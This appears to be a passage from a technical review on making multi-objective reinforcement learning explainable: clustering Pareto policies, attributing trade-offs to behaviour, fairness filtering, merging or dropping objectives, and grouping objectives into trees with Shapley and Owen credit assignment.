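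Each grouping has one silhouette for results and another for behaviour. Improving one may lower the other, so choosing a grouping is itself a problem with two objectives. Osika and colleagues solve it with Pareto-Set Analysis (PAN), an evolutionary algorithm from work on engineering design and similar one-off decisions. PAN starts with random groupings, repeatedly merges, splits and recombines their groups, and keeps the groupings with the best combinations of silhouettes. The user receives several groupings and can choose one that favours results, favours behaviour or balances the two.

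The researchers compared PAN with k-medoids, a common method that builds each group around a representative member. They ran k-medoids on the results alone and on the behaviour alone, for every possible number of groups. The scores below are hypervolumes (maximum 4), which here measure how well a set of groupings covers the possible combinations of the two silhouettes.

| Environment | PAN | k-medoids |
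|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

PAN has a clear lead only in the last row, where the paper is inconsistent. Its text lists a mountain-car environment among the four and doesn't mention a lunar lander, so it is unclear which problem produced the large gain. The comparison also favours PAN somewhat, because k-medoids did not optimise for a compromise between results and behaviour.

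### Twelve drivers on a highway

The highway example shows more clearly why behaviour matters. The agent's objectives were driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. Osika and colleagues tried 1,000 weight vectors and found only twelve undominated policies. All twelve avoided collisions well, so the only real trade-off was between driving fast and keeping to the right.

The researchers then grouped the twelve policies by results and, separately, by behaviour. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most values were close to zero, so in this example, knowing which policies achieved similar results was almost no help in predicting which ones drove alike.

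Videos of the important states showed differences in behaviour that the value vectors did not. Of three fast policies with similar values, two overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third always stayed far behind the car in front. In the slower groups, a compromise grouping moved two policies so that those more inclined to overtake were together, but this divided the policies less neatly by their results.

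The record of behaviour is crude, though. It contains the states but not the actions the policy took in them, so two policies that took opposite actions in the same five states would look identical. The distance also compares states by position, first with first and second with second, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would look different.

Osika and colleagues suggest showing users without technical training only one representative policy from each group. This is safer than showing a group's average, which may describe a result that no policy in the group achieves. They did not test either kind of summary with people, and they call user studies a critical next step.

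No environment in these experiments had more than four objectives, and grouping by results is likely to become harder with twelve. Suppose each objective's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With two objectives, the squared distance between two policies has a standard deviation of 84 per cent of its average, so some pairs are much closer than others. With twelve, the figure falls to 34 per cent, so the policies are all at fairly similar distances from one another and no grouping stands out. Correlated objectives would weaken this effect. But even with four clear groups, a user would have to compare four representative policies with twelve values each, or 48 numbers.

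### Finding the behaviour behind a trade-off

Groups of policies show which results are available, but not what a policy does to achieve them. *TREX*, which identified HalfCheetah's slow hops, addresses this by grouping stretches of behaviour within a policy. For each of three robots and three weight settings, Rajapakse and colleagues recorded 25 runs of up to 500 steps, with 5 per cent random actions for variety. A neural network turned each short piece of these recordings into a list of numbers that the clustering algorithm could compare. The number of clusters, chosen using the silhouette, ranged from three to six.

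The table gives the full results for HalfCheetah at equal weights. Each row compares an imitation trained without one cluster to the imitation trained on all the pieces.

| Cluster left out | Speed | Energy saving | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +34% | −15% | 0.488 |
| 1 | +24% | −6% | 0.297 |
| 2 | −29% | +11% | 0.394 |

Cluster 0 contained slow hops and cluster 2 contained long, fast strides, so it makes sense that leaving each one out had opposite effects on the robot's speed. Cluster 1 is harder to explain, because the robot sped up without it even though its strides were reportedly also long and fast.

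The paper's discussion reverses the finding for cluster 0 and credits those pieces with driving speed. This mistake is easy to make because Rajapakse and colleagues subtract the new total from the old one, so an improvement appears as a negative number.

### Checking the score

The score in the last column should show how strongly a cluster affects the trade-off. The printed formula is:

score = |w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₁|

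Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights and Δ₁ is the relative change in the first objective. The formula omits the change in the second objective and gives zero for every cluster when the weights are equal. The researchers presumably meant |w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|. This version fits all twelve published scores for Swimmer and seven of the nine for Ant, whose two objectives are the distances it covers along two axes. The other two Ant scores are listed under equal weights but fit only if the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. All twelve HalfCheetah scores match the unweighted difference |Δ₁ − Δ₂|.

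The corrected formula would not change which cluster has the highest score at any setting, but it would affect comparisons between robots. At equal weights, the highest published scores are 0.488 for HalfCheetah and 0.363 for Swimmer. If HalfCheetah's score included the weights, it would be 0.244, so Swimmer would have the largest shift.

A cluster can have a high score even when it helps both objectives rather than trading one for the other. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, leaving out one of Ant's clusters reduced the distance along the first axis by 15 per cent and along the second by 61 per cent. Both objectives got worse, but the cluster's score of 0.418 is the highest for that robot. Readers therefore need the change along each axis as well as the score.

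An imitation's errors can also be larger than the effects it is meant to reveal. When Swimmer's weights favoured energy, the original agent collected about 51 points for speed, while the imitation trained on all the pieces collected about 70, 36 per cent more. Leaving out a cluster changed the imitation's speed total by at most 28 per cent. Some of these changes may be due to chance in training, and the published tables give only one total per imitation, with no measure of variation.

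### What TREX would cost with twelve objectives

Rajapakse and colleagues suggest a "combinatorial" extension. If this means one score for each pair of objectives in each cluster, a policy with twelve objectives and four clusters would have 264 scores. Listing the change in each objective for each cluster would take only 48 numbers and be more informative.

Comparing different weights would require far more work. With two objectives, a grid in steps of one quarter has five weight vectors, and the experiments used the middle three. With twelve objectives, the same grid has 1,365, even though none of them gives weight to more than four objectives. The nine settings in the experiments produced 33 clusters, or nearly four each. At four clusters per weight vector, researchers would have to train 6,825 imitations, five for each vector, and someone would have to watch videos of 5,460 clusters. An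 authority that has already chosen its weights would need only five imitations, so *TREX* is much more practical for explaining one policy than for comparing many.

A newer method might remove most of the retraining. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) train a policy once on all the data and use its gradients to estimate how it would differ if trained on various subsets. They then fit a curve that predicts performance from the choice of subset. The curve can also capture interactions, such as two stretches of behaviour that help only together.

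In tests that left out whole training tasks, the predicted effects had rank correlations with the true effects of 0.41, 0.80 and 0.91 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.37, 0.71 and 0.16 for the best earlier methods. Two obstacles remain before the method could replace the imitations in *TREX*. First, it predicts only a single figure for overall performance, so an explanation would need a separate prediction for each objective. Second, its estimates are accurate only for small changes to the policy. The error was about 2 per cent or less when the policy's parameters changed by up to 1 per cent, but rose to around 10 per cent for changes of up to 5 per cent, and leaving out an entire cluster may change the policy by more than that.

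### Keeping only the fair policies

Another way to simplify a large set of policies is to discard more of them. If the objectives are benefits to different groups of people, users may not want policies that help one group a great deal and neglect the rest. Lorenz dominance turns this preference into a rule that needs no weights.

The rule sorts each value vector from lowest to highest and then computes running totals. For (8, 0), the sorted vector is (0, 8) and the running totals are 0 and 8. For (5, 3), they are 3 and 8. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals dominate the other's in the ordinary sense, so (5, 3) eliminates (8, 0). Both policies give the same total benefit, but (5, 3) gives more of it to the worse-off group. The rule also eliminates every policy that ordinary dominance would.

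Michailidis and colleagues add a setting, λ, that controls how strict the rule is. The rule then compares policies by λ times the sorted vector plus (1 − λ) times its running totals. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 the rule compares only the sorted vectors, ignoring which group gets which value, and the most policies survive. Raising λ can only add policies to the set, so a user can start with a short list and extend it gradually.

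Two of their transport lines show how this works. One gives three groups rewards of (52, 61, 47), and the other gives them (33, 63, 50). Neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense, because the second line is better for two of the groups. The running totals are (47, 99, 160) for the first and (33, 83, 146) for the second, so the first line eliminates the second at λ = 0. It still does so up to λ = 0.875. Above that, the second line stays in the set because its best-served group receives a slightly higher reward.

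In the Xi'an experiment, the standard algorithm ended up with more than sixty policies at ten objectives. A counterpart that used Lorenz dominance learned fewer than ten policies at every number of objectives from two to ten. With ten objectives, a user would have fewer than 100 values to read, compared with more than 600. The shorter lists were also fairer, as measured by a score that combines total benefit with equality.

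With more than four objectives, the fair policies also covered more of the objective space, even though their algorithm was designed to ignore part of it. This is probably because the standard algorithm had too many different policies to imitate and learned them badly.

Michailidis and colleagues note that even with Lorenz dominance, the list can grow exponentially in theory. One variant of their algorithm, which steered learning towards an equal split of the highest total reward, kept its list short for up to six objectives. With more than six, the list grew until it was nearly as long as the standard algorithm's.

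The rule can also keep policies that look unfair. The running totals for (8, 0) are 0 and 8, and those for (3, 4) are 3 and 7. Because the final total for (8, 0) is one point higher, neither pair dominates the other, and (8, 0) stays on the list.

Sorting also discards the names of the objectives, which is a more serious limitation for the reservoir. A policy that scores 9 on dam safety and 2 on the wetland counts as equal to one that scores 2 on dam safety and 9 on the wetland. Few people would accept this for dam safety and a wetland, though it is reasonable for city districts with equal claims to a transport line and might suit farming areas that share irrigation water.

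### A few base policies

Besides helping with fairness, a small set makes the choice of policy easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues train a handful of policies from the start and select the one with the highest weighted sum for the user's weights, so the explanation only has to compare a few totals. They tested sets of two to five policies, and coverage of the objective space was best with three for HalfCheetah and Hopper (a one-legged robot) and five for Ant.

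How many policies a problem needs depends on how its objectives conflict. If they all favour the same behaviour, one policy is enough. If two objectives trade off at a constant rate, two extreme policies are enough, because the user can mix them to reach any point in between. Curved fronts need more policies. For Hopper, mixtures of three policies reproduced the behaviour of the best policies for many different weights with an error of 0.443, and with fifteen policies the error was still 0.231. Three policies can therefore perform well but be a poor guide to how the others behave.

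### Describing the directions between policies

A program could describe one policy and how to move from it to its neighbours, rather than list every policy. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Wang and Herrmann, 2025) presents LLE-MORL mainly as a faster way to find a Pareto front, but the method also provides this kind of description. It relies on the observation that a small change to a policy's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, often has a predictable effect on all the objectives.

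The method works in five steps:

1. Train several base policies with weights spread evenly over the possible range.
2. Retrain each base policy briefly with slightly different weights, once for each objective except one, and record how its parameters change.
3. Treat each recorded change as a direction, and create new policies by taking steps of various sizes along one or more directions, without any further training.
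4. Measure the results of the new policies and discard the dominated ones.
5. Train the remaining policies briefly to improve them.

With two objectives, each base policy has one direction, which works like a slider that trades, for example, speed against energy savings. With twelve objectives there are eleven sliders, matching the eleven exchange rates at a smooth point of the front. Each slider can change all twelve objectives, so fully describing the neighbourhood of one reservoir policy would take 132 numbers, far fewer than listing every nearby policy.

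The sliders work only near the policy they belong to. Xia and colleagues trained two Swimmer policies separately with different weights, then briefly retrained the first with the second one's weights. Its results moved close to the second policy's, but its parameters stayed close to their original values. Two policies with similar results can therefore have very different parameters, and no single set of sliders covers the whole front. In one test, the brief retraining made the policy jump to a different part of the front, so its slider passed through two separate families of policies.

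Assuming the true front is smooth, the researchers prove a limit on how far the new policies can fall from it. The limit grows with the number of directions and, once the steps are large, with the square of the step size. For a step of length one, all else equal, the limit is about seven times as large with eleven directions as with one.

The test problems had two or three objectives. On the two problems with three, LLE-MORL covered more of the objective space than the best of four competing algorithms, by 18 per cent on Hopper and 34 per cent on Ant. One competitor gave a slightly higher average benefit to users with different weights. The paper has "interpretability" in its title but reports no test of whether people understand the directions. Helping users select a policy was not its main aim.

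The third step, creating the new policies, becomes impractical with many objectives. If the program tries five step sizes in each direction, it creates 5 new policies around each base policy when there are two objectives, 25 when there are three, and 48,828,125 when there are twelve. At one second each, measuring the results of that many policies would take about a year and a half. If the twelve objectives could be reduced to four, the program would create only 125 new policies around each base policy, and a user would have three sliders to understand instead of eleven.

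## Can many objectives be merged into a few?

An agent with twelve rewards could learn from four, each combining several of the originals. Park and Sung developed a method of this kind to make learning easier when there are many objectives. The method might also shorten explanations, because a user would compare four gains and losses instead of twelve, but this would help only if the user understood what the four stand for.

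### From many rewards to a few

The method uses a table of numbers, the matrix A, to turn d rewards into m merged rewards:

merged reward i = Aᵢ₁r₁ + Aᵢ₂r₂ + … + Aᵢ_d r_d

Each row of A defines one merged objective, and the row's entries, or loadings, set how much each original objective counts. Park and Sung require every loading to be positive and every row to sum to one, so each merged reward is a weighted average of all the original rewards.

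In a simpler example, where some loadings are zero, a reservoir agent has rewards for irrigation, city water and power. It averages the first two into a "supply" reward and keeps power separate, so rewards of (4, 2, 7) become (3, 7). A user who gives supply a weight of 0.6 and power a weight of 0.4 in effect gives the original objectives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. But no weights on the merged objectives can make irrigation count more than city water. Merging simplifies learning partly because it rules out most of the possible weight vectors.

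### Why a dominated policy cannot slip through

If no loading is negative and every original objective has a positive loading on at least one merged objective, then any policy that is undominated on the merged objectives is also undominated on the original ones.

To prove this, suppose policy π′ dominates policy π before merging, and let D be the value vector of π′ minus that of π.

1. D has no negative entries and at least one positive entry, say for objective j.
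2. Merging only multiplies and adds, so the difference between the merged value vectors is AD. Neither A nor D has negative entries, so AD has none either.
3. Objective j has a positive loading in some merged objective i, so entry i of AD is positive.

Therefore π′ still dominates π after merging. A policy that nothing dominates after merging can't have been dominated before.

Park and Sung's stricter condition, that every loading is positive, also covers users who give some merged objectives no weight. In the reservoir example, a user who cares only about power would be indifferent between policies worth (6, 6, 5) and (4, 4, 5), although the first dominates the second. If every loading is positive, a dominated policy is worse on every merged objective, so it cannot be the best choice under any weights.

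The guarantee does not hold when loadings are negative. If a merged objective is the first reward minus the second, a policy with values (5, 5) scores 0 and a policy with values (5, 3) scores 2, so the agent prefers the dominated policy.

### Good options can disappear

The converse of the guarantee is false, as three policies for the same reservoir show.

| Policy | Irrigation | City water | Power | Merged supply | Power after merging |
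|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Power first | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Farms first | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

No policy dominates another before merging, but afterwards the balanced policy dominates "farms first", so "farms first" disappears from the list. A user with weights of 0.8 for irrigation and 0.1 for each other objective would have scored "farms first" at 8.5 and the balanced policy at 5.9.

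With more objectives, merging can hide many policies. In the earlier calculation with twelve independent objectives, about 902 of 1,000 random value vectors were undominated. If the agent averages the objectives in four groups of three, the merged objectives are still independent, and the same recursion gives about 76 undominated vectors. The guarantee means that all 76 were among the original 902, so merging hides about 826. A river authority may welcome the shorter list, but which policies are left out depends on loadings that nobody at the authority chose.

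The loss is smaller when the merged objectives tend to agree. If irrigation and city water ranked all policies in the same order, averaging them would hide no trade-off between them.

### Sixteen lanes at one junction

Park and Sung choose the loadings by training a second neural network to reconstruct the original rewards from the merged ones. The program adjusts the loadings and this network together to reduce the squared reconstruction error. If two rewards always rise and fall together, one merged number can carry the information in both.

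All this happens while the agent learns. Every loading starts at 1/d, so the merged objectives are identical at first. The program updates the loadings every five steps, using rewards the agent has already collected. The softmax function keeps the loadings positive and makes each row add up to one.

The main test was a simulated road junction with four approaches and four incoming lanes on each. Each of the sixteen rewards was the waiting time in one lane, counted as a negative number. Every 20 seconds, the agent chose one of four signal phases, such as a green light for left turns from the north and south. Park and Sung merged the sixteen rewards into four and compared their method with four others:

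- The same learning algorithm with all sixteen rewards.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the combinations of rewards that vary the most and allows negative loadings.
- A version of PCA without negative loadings.
- An autoencoder, which compresses the rewards with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

They ran each method eight times, discarded the runs with the highest and lowest hypervolume (coverage of the objective space), and averaged the other six. They also reported sparsity, which measures the squared gaps between neighbouring results.

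| Method | Hypervolume (×10⁶¹, higher is better) | Sparsity (×10⁵, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen rewards | 4.4 | 1,842 |
| PCA | 0 | 3,837 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 7,834 |
| Non-negative PCA | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| Park and Sung | 166.9 | 2.3 |

Merging the rewards gave a hypervolume about 38 times that of learning from all sixteen. This ratio depends heavily on the reference point, the worst result that still counts. In the main comparison, where the reference point was a total of −10,000 per lane, the policies covered about 17 per cent of the possible volume with merging and 0.4 per cent without it. At −40,000, the figures were about 68 and 37 per cent, a ratio of 1.8, so "38 times" overstates the advantage of merging.

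Low sparsity can also mislead, because policies crowded into a small region have small gaps between them. A better measure of how well the policies suit different users is their average score over 15,504 weightings of the original sixteen lanes, using the best policy for each weighting. This average was −2,000 with merging and −3,400 without it, although the results without merging varied greatly between runs.

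The positive loadings were essential. When Park and Sung allowed negative ones, the hypervolume fell to zero, meaning that no policy stayed within the limit on every lane. Dropping only the rule that rows add up to one reduced the hypervolume from 166.9 to 46.8. Even in the best version of non-negative PCA, the four merged objectives had become copies of one another.

Even two merged objectives did well, with a hypervolume of about 140 in the same units. This is encouraging for short explanations, but the junction's objectives may be unusually easy to merge. With only four signal phases, several lanes get a green light at once, so their waiting times probably rise and fall together. In a second test, merging a lunar lander's five objectives into three raised the hypervolume by a factor of 8.3.

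### A blend without a name

Park and Sung wanted to improve learning. They ran no tests with people and do not report the loadings their agent learned. An explanation would need those loadings, because a driver could not interpret "merged objective 2 rose by three units" without them. With sixteen lanes and four merged objectives, there are 64 loadings, all nonzero. Merging the reservoir's twelve objectives into four in the same way would produce 48 loadings, four times as many numbers as in the original table of gains and losses.

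At the junction, all the rewards are waiting times, so a blend of them is a kind of average delay, but a blend of dam safety, irrigation and wetland rewards has no obvious meaning.

The agent also loses the separate values that an RDX needs. Its network learns four values for each action, so they can't be used to show how a choice would affect one particular lane. Somebody could train another network to predict all sixteen values for the finished policy, but the user would then have sixteen values to read again.

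Users would have trouble stating their priorities too. Park and Sung note that a practical version would need to convert a user's weights for the original objectives into weights for the merged ones, which they leave to future work. Some weights have no exact counterpart. For example, a user could not put all the weight on one lane, because every merged objective includes all sixteen.

### Ten objectives at a Japanese dam

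Merged objectives are easier to name when most of the loadings are close to zero. Giuliani, Galelli and Soncini-Sessa (2014), in *A dimensionality reduction approach for Many-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, merged ten objectives for Tono Dam in western Japan into five. They simulated the dam under 100 partly random release plans and applied non-negative PCA to the results. The five components kept about 77 per cent of the variance in results between plans.

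| Component | Loadings above 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three measures of irrigation shortage (0.60, 0.57, 0.56) |
| 2 | Two measures of water temperature (0.63, 0.61), algae (0.48) |
| 3 | Irrigation shortage in May (0.99) |
| 4 | Irrigation shortage in winter (1.00) |
| 5 | Sediment removal (0.93), reservoir level (0.38) |

Each of the ten objectives appears exactly once in this table, and no omitted loading is above 0.13. A person could give most of the components a rough name, such as "May irrigation" for the third, but the fifth is harder to name. It combines sediment removal and reservoir level, which were only weakly correlated (0.11) and may have been grouped mainly because neither fitted anywhere else.

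An earlier study of the dam had kept five of the ten objectives and dropped the rest, so Giuliani and colleagues could compare merging with dropping, using the same learning algorithm and the same 36 weight vectors. Merging gave better results for irrigation in winter and May. The earlier study had dropped those two objectives because a general irrigation measure seemed to represent them, but that measure had a correlation of only 0.13 with the winter shortage. Merging also did better on algae and temperature.

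Performance on reservoir level suffered because its loading in the fifth component was less than half that of sediment removal. A user who saw only that component's total could easily miss this. Merging objectives also lost the policies that are best for a single objective, while dropping objectives kept some of them.

Each policy took about 20 hours to design and simulate, so 36 policies took 30 days. Exploring all ten objectives in the same way would have required 1,033 policies and about 2.4 years.

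Giuliani and colleagues designed the components to improve performance. They did not test whether people understood them, and they list interpreting them as future work. Eight years later, a student project proposal from Politecnico di Milano, *Reducing complexity in many objective water resource optimization problems* (2022), still included finding new ways to present and communicate such reduced problems.

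### Dropping objectives instead

Dropping objectives avoids the naming problem, since those that remain keep their own names and units. In *Are All Objectives Necessary?*, Brockhoff and Zitzler (2006) asked whether objectives could be dropped from optimisation problems in general. Their later work, *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, provides exact algorithms and faster approximate ones that remove objectives while preserving as much as possible of the dominance structure, meaning which options dominate which. They demonstrated the algorithms on radar signal design and standard test functions. The abstract mentions no tests with people.

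Preserving dominance doesn't guarantee that the remaining objectives are the ones people care about. Suppose three policies score (1, 3, 9), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 5) on irrigation, power and wetland. Irrigation and power conflict for every pair of policies, so no policy dominates another, with or without the wetland objective. But a user who cares mainly about the wetland would still want to know that the first policy scores 9 on it and the second only 1.

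This problem gets worse as objectives are added. Among twenty random policies with eleven independent objectives, the expected number of pairs in which one policy dominates the other is 20 × 19/2¹¹, or about 0.19, so the chance that there are no such pairs is at least 81 per cent. If a user is choosing among twenty policies with twelve objectives, dropping any one objective will therefore usually leave the dominance structure unchanged, however important that objective is.

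Another approach selects objectives by what the user seems to care about. *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* distinguishes irrelevant objectives, which the program optimises but the user ignores, from hidden ones, which the user considers but the program does not optimise. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) proposes a method for detecting both kinds while a user ranks candidate solutions. On synthetic problems, the method improved the final solutions and reduced computation. Its advantage for explanation is that it keeps objectives that affect the user's choices, even those that have no effect on dominance.

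### Merging only for the explanation

A program can also optimise for all its objectives and merge them only to explain the results. Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues (2023) did this for software design in *ExTrA*. One of their examples is a system that monitors patients remotely and can be built from different commercial services. Its design has to balance response time, reliability and cost.

The researchers applied PCA to 3,750 samples of possible designs, each described by 79 variables covering design choices and the resulting qualities. The first two components kept 76 per cent of the variance, so they could draw each variable as a point on a flat chart. Two variables are positively correlated if they lie in similar directions from the centre and negatively correlated if they lie in opposite directions. The chart showed that reliable designs tended to be fast but expensive, and that one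 alarm service contributed strongly to this pattern. When the researchers made that service slower and less reliable, its point moved to reflect the change.

Negative loadings are not a problem here, because no agent has to maximise the components. The chart also keeps the names of the original qualities. Across five versions of two systems, with three to five qualities each, the first two components explained 88 per cent of the variance on average, and 72 per cent of the variables were unimportant enough to leave out.

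But a variable that explains little of the overall variance can still be important for predicting one quality. In the patient-monitoring system, the maximum number of timeouts was not among the important variables on the chart, yet the decision tree for predicting reliability first splits on whether this number is below two. Using PCA and decision trees together, as Cámara and colleagues do, helps to catch such cases. They did not test either method with software designers.

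The same group applied these techniques to a robot that balances travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023), Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues generated policies for many different weightings and sorted the policies into four clusters. They chose the cluster names themselves: fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. A decision tree showed how the weights determined which way the robot went at an important location.

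Some patterns in such a chart come from the method and not from the robot. The weights of the three qualities always add up to one, so sampling them evenly would make them negatively correlated even if the qualities never conflicted. Wohlrab and colleagues observe this negative correlation and conclude from it that users must decide which qualities to prioritise. Only the correlations among the results, such as fewer intrusions going with more collisions, are evidence of a real trade-off. They evaluated whether the approach was feasible and how much information it kept, but deliberately did not evaluate usability.

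In *Focusing on What Matters*, Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues describe using these techniques in software design, manufacturing and robot planning. They say that having fewer variables reduces cognitive complexity, but the abstract reports no measurements of how well people understood the results.

The closest evidence from people comes from the earlier study of reward explanations, where combining features into broader concepts was associated with a lower workload. PCA selects components that preserve variance, and these may not match any concept a user has. Starting with groups that people can already name would avoid this problem, though the objectives in a group might not rise and fall together.

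## Does grouping objectives into a tree keep explanations short and true?

An objective tree puts individual objectives at the bottom, named groups above them and, if necessary, larger groups above those. An explanation can then start with a few group totals and list a group's members only when the reader needs them. Groups such as flood protection and water supply need no new names, because people who run reservoirs already use these terms.

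### Trees in decision analysis

Decision analysts have used such trees since the 1970s, mainly to help people choose weights. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) describes two well-known methods. Multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, scores each option on every objective and combines the scores using weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, people compare objectives two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9.

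Grouping objectives into a tree greatly reduces the number of pairwise comparisons needed to set their weights. Comparing twelve objectives in pairs takes 66 comparisons. Splitting them into four groups of three takes only 18, with six between the groups and three inside each group. The weight of an objective is the product of the weights on the path down to it. If flood protection gets 0.4 of the total weight and town flooding gets half of that, town flooding has a weight of 0.2.

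Analysts can build a tree of objectives by dividing broad aims or by clustering detailed objectives. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues quote Keeney's description of the task as "much more art than science".

Trees used in practice are large by the standards of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 61 of them from environmental and energy decisions, with an average of 14.6 objectives at the lowest level and a maximum of 51. A reservoir with twelve objectives would be an ordinary case. IPBES's *The use of a web-based multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA)* describes a similar one, the regulation of Lake Päijänne in Finland, where hydropower and flood protection for farmland had to accommodate recreation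 and the environment. These cases show that people can use trees to organise many objectives of their own, which is easier than using a tree to understand an agent's choice.

Reinforcement learning has at least one small tree of objectives. In the Lunar Lander example, Juozapaitis and colleagues divided a single shaping reward into four. Without this division, their explanations could not have singled out speed and distance.

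### Two terms instead of twelve

The reservoir's twelve objectives fit naturally into four groups. The figures are the same as before, and each is the advantage of releasing water over holding it.

| Group | Members | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Town flooding +6, dam safety +4, farmland flooding +3 | 13 | 0 | +13 |
| Supply | City water −5, irrigation −3, industry −1 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
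| Power | This month +5, next season −4, grid stability −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| River | Fish migration +2, wetland +1, water temperature −2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The agent releases the water because the gain in flood protection is larger than the loss in supply. An MSX, the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses, involves only these two terms when computed from the group totals, compared with ten when computed from the individual objectives.

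Some of this saving comes from leaving losses out of the calculation. The individual losses add up to 16, but supply is the only group with a negative total, at −9. The other 7 units of loss are in power and river, where gains offset them. Flood protection's 13 units outweigh the 9 lost in supply but not the full 16, so it would be false to tell a user that flood protection alone outweighs all the losses from the release.

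### When gains and losses cancel

Power's total of zero suggests that the release has no effect on power. In fact, it produces more electricity this month at the expense of next season's supply and the stability of the grid. A simple measure can flag this:

cancellation = 1 − |group total| / (sum of the absolute values of its members)

Cancellation is 1 − 0/10, or 100 per cent, for power and 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent, for river. Flood and supply have no cancellation because the members of each group all point in the same direction. One possible rule for opening groups is to show every group's total and also list the members of any group with more than 50 per cent cancellation. Both the measure and the rule were made up for this example and are not established methods.

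For the reservoir, the rule gives four group totals and the values of the six objectives in the power and river groups. That is ten numbers, only two fewer than in the original table, but the reader can see at once which groups need attention.

However, a percentage doesn't show how large the gains and losses are. A group with a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 has 100 per cent cancellation, but few readers would want to see inside it. A group with a gain of 20 and a loss of 6 has only 46 per cent, so it would stay closed even though its loss is larger than the city's loss of water. A better rule might open a group when the smaller of its gain and loss reaches a minimum size. With a minimum of three units, only the power group would open, and the explanation would have seven numbers.

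Trees with several levels can also hide conflicts. Suppose supply and power belong to a larger group called "economy". Economy's cancellation is zero if calculated from its two subgroup totals, −9 and 0, but 53 per cent if calculated from its six individual objectives. The calculation therefore has to start from the individual objectives at every level, because subgroup totals leave out any conflict that has already cancelled within them.

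### The same release with no losses

A regulator may care more about who gains and who loses than about types of benefit. The same twelve figures can also be grouped by the people they affect.

| Group | Members | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | Town flooding +6, dam safety +4, city water −5, industry −1 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Farmers | Farmland flooding +3, irrigation −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
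| Power company | This month +5, next season −4, grid stability −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| River | Fish migration +2, wetland +1, water temperature −2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The release takes some of the city's water and some farmers' irrigation, but no group has a negative total, so it appears to harm nobody. The arithmetic is correct, and the total is still +5. The zero for farmers is especially misleading if the farmers protected from flooding are not the ones who need the irrigation.

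This can happen without bad faith, since grouping effects by the people they affect is sensible. There are 611,501 ways to divide twelve objectives into four groups. Depending on the grouping, the negative totals for this one decision can add up to anything from zero to 16. A designer who could choose the tree after seeing the decision could make the release's downsides look negligible or very large.

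The 50 per cent rule would open all four new groups and show 16 numbers, more than the ungrouped table. The extra length is inconvenient, but it correctly indicates that these groups are no good for summarising this decision.

A safer tree would report each group's gains and losses separately, without subtracting one from the other. In both tables, the gains total 21 and the losses total 16, as they would under any other grouping. These totals also stay the same at higher levels of a tree, because a larger group's gains are the sum of its subgroups' gains, and likewise for losses. Reporting four groups this way takes at most eight numbers.

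The townspeople's loss of 6 could be one serious problem or several small ones, so the explanation should also name the largest loss in each group and let readers see which objectives the group contains. The designer should fix the tree in advance and use it for every decision, so that nobody can pick whichever tree makes a decision look best.

### Sharing credit when objectives interact

Group totals are easy to calculate for the reservoir agent because it adds up its objectives. If the value of one objective depends on another, somebody first has to decide how much credit each one deserves. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine turning option x into option y by switching one objective at a time and noting how much each switch changes the overall score. An objective's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

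φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of objectives that does not include i. The number of objectives is n, the size of S is |S|, and v(S) is the change in the score when only the objectives in S have switched.

The Shapley value doesn't account for groups, which can distort the result. Suppose a score rises by 6 only if the wetland improves and at least one of city water and irrigation improves too. In four of the six orders in which the three can improve, the wetland comes after at least one of the others and gets all 6 points. Its Shapley value is therefore 4, and city water and irrigation get 1 each. If city water and irrigation were a single objective called "supply", supply and the wetland would get 3 each. Describing supply in more detail is enough to raise the wetland's credit from 3 to 4.

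The Owen value avoids this by using only the orders that keep the members of each group together. City water and irrigation must now switch one right after the other, so the wetland switches either before both or after both. The wetland gets 3 points, and the other two get 1.5 each. Supply's total is 3, the same as if it were one objective.

Labreuche and Fossier (2018), in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, extend this to trees of any depth. Their index for an individual objective is:

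Iᵢ = (1/|Π|) Σ [ U(just after i switches) − U(just before i switches) ]

U is the overall score, and the sum runs over Π, the set of orders that keep the objectives under each node of the tree next to each other. With the reservoir's first tree, 31,104 of the 479,001,600 possible orders are in Π. A group's index is the sum of its members' indices.

Their main example is a maritime patrol that has to decide which ships to intercept. Three scores between 0 and 1 feed into a ship's priority: M for a mismatch between its identification data and the radar, S for suspicion of smuggling, and E for its ability to escape. The formula is:

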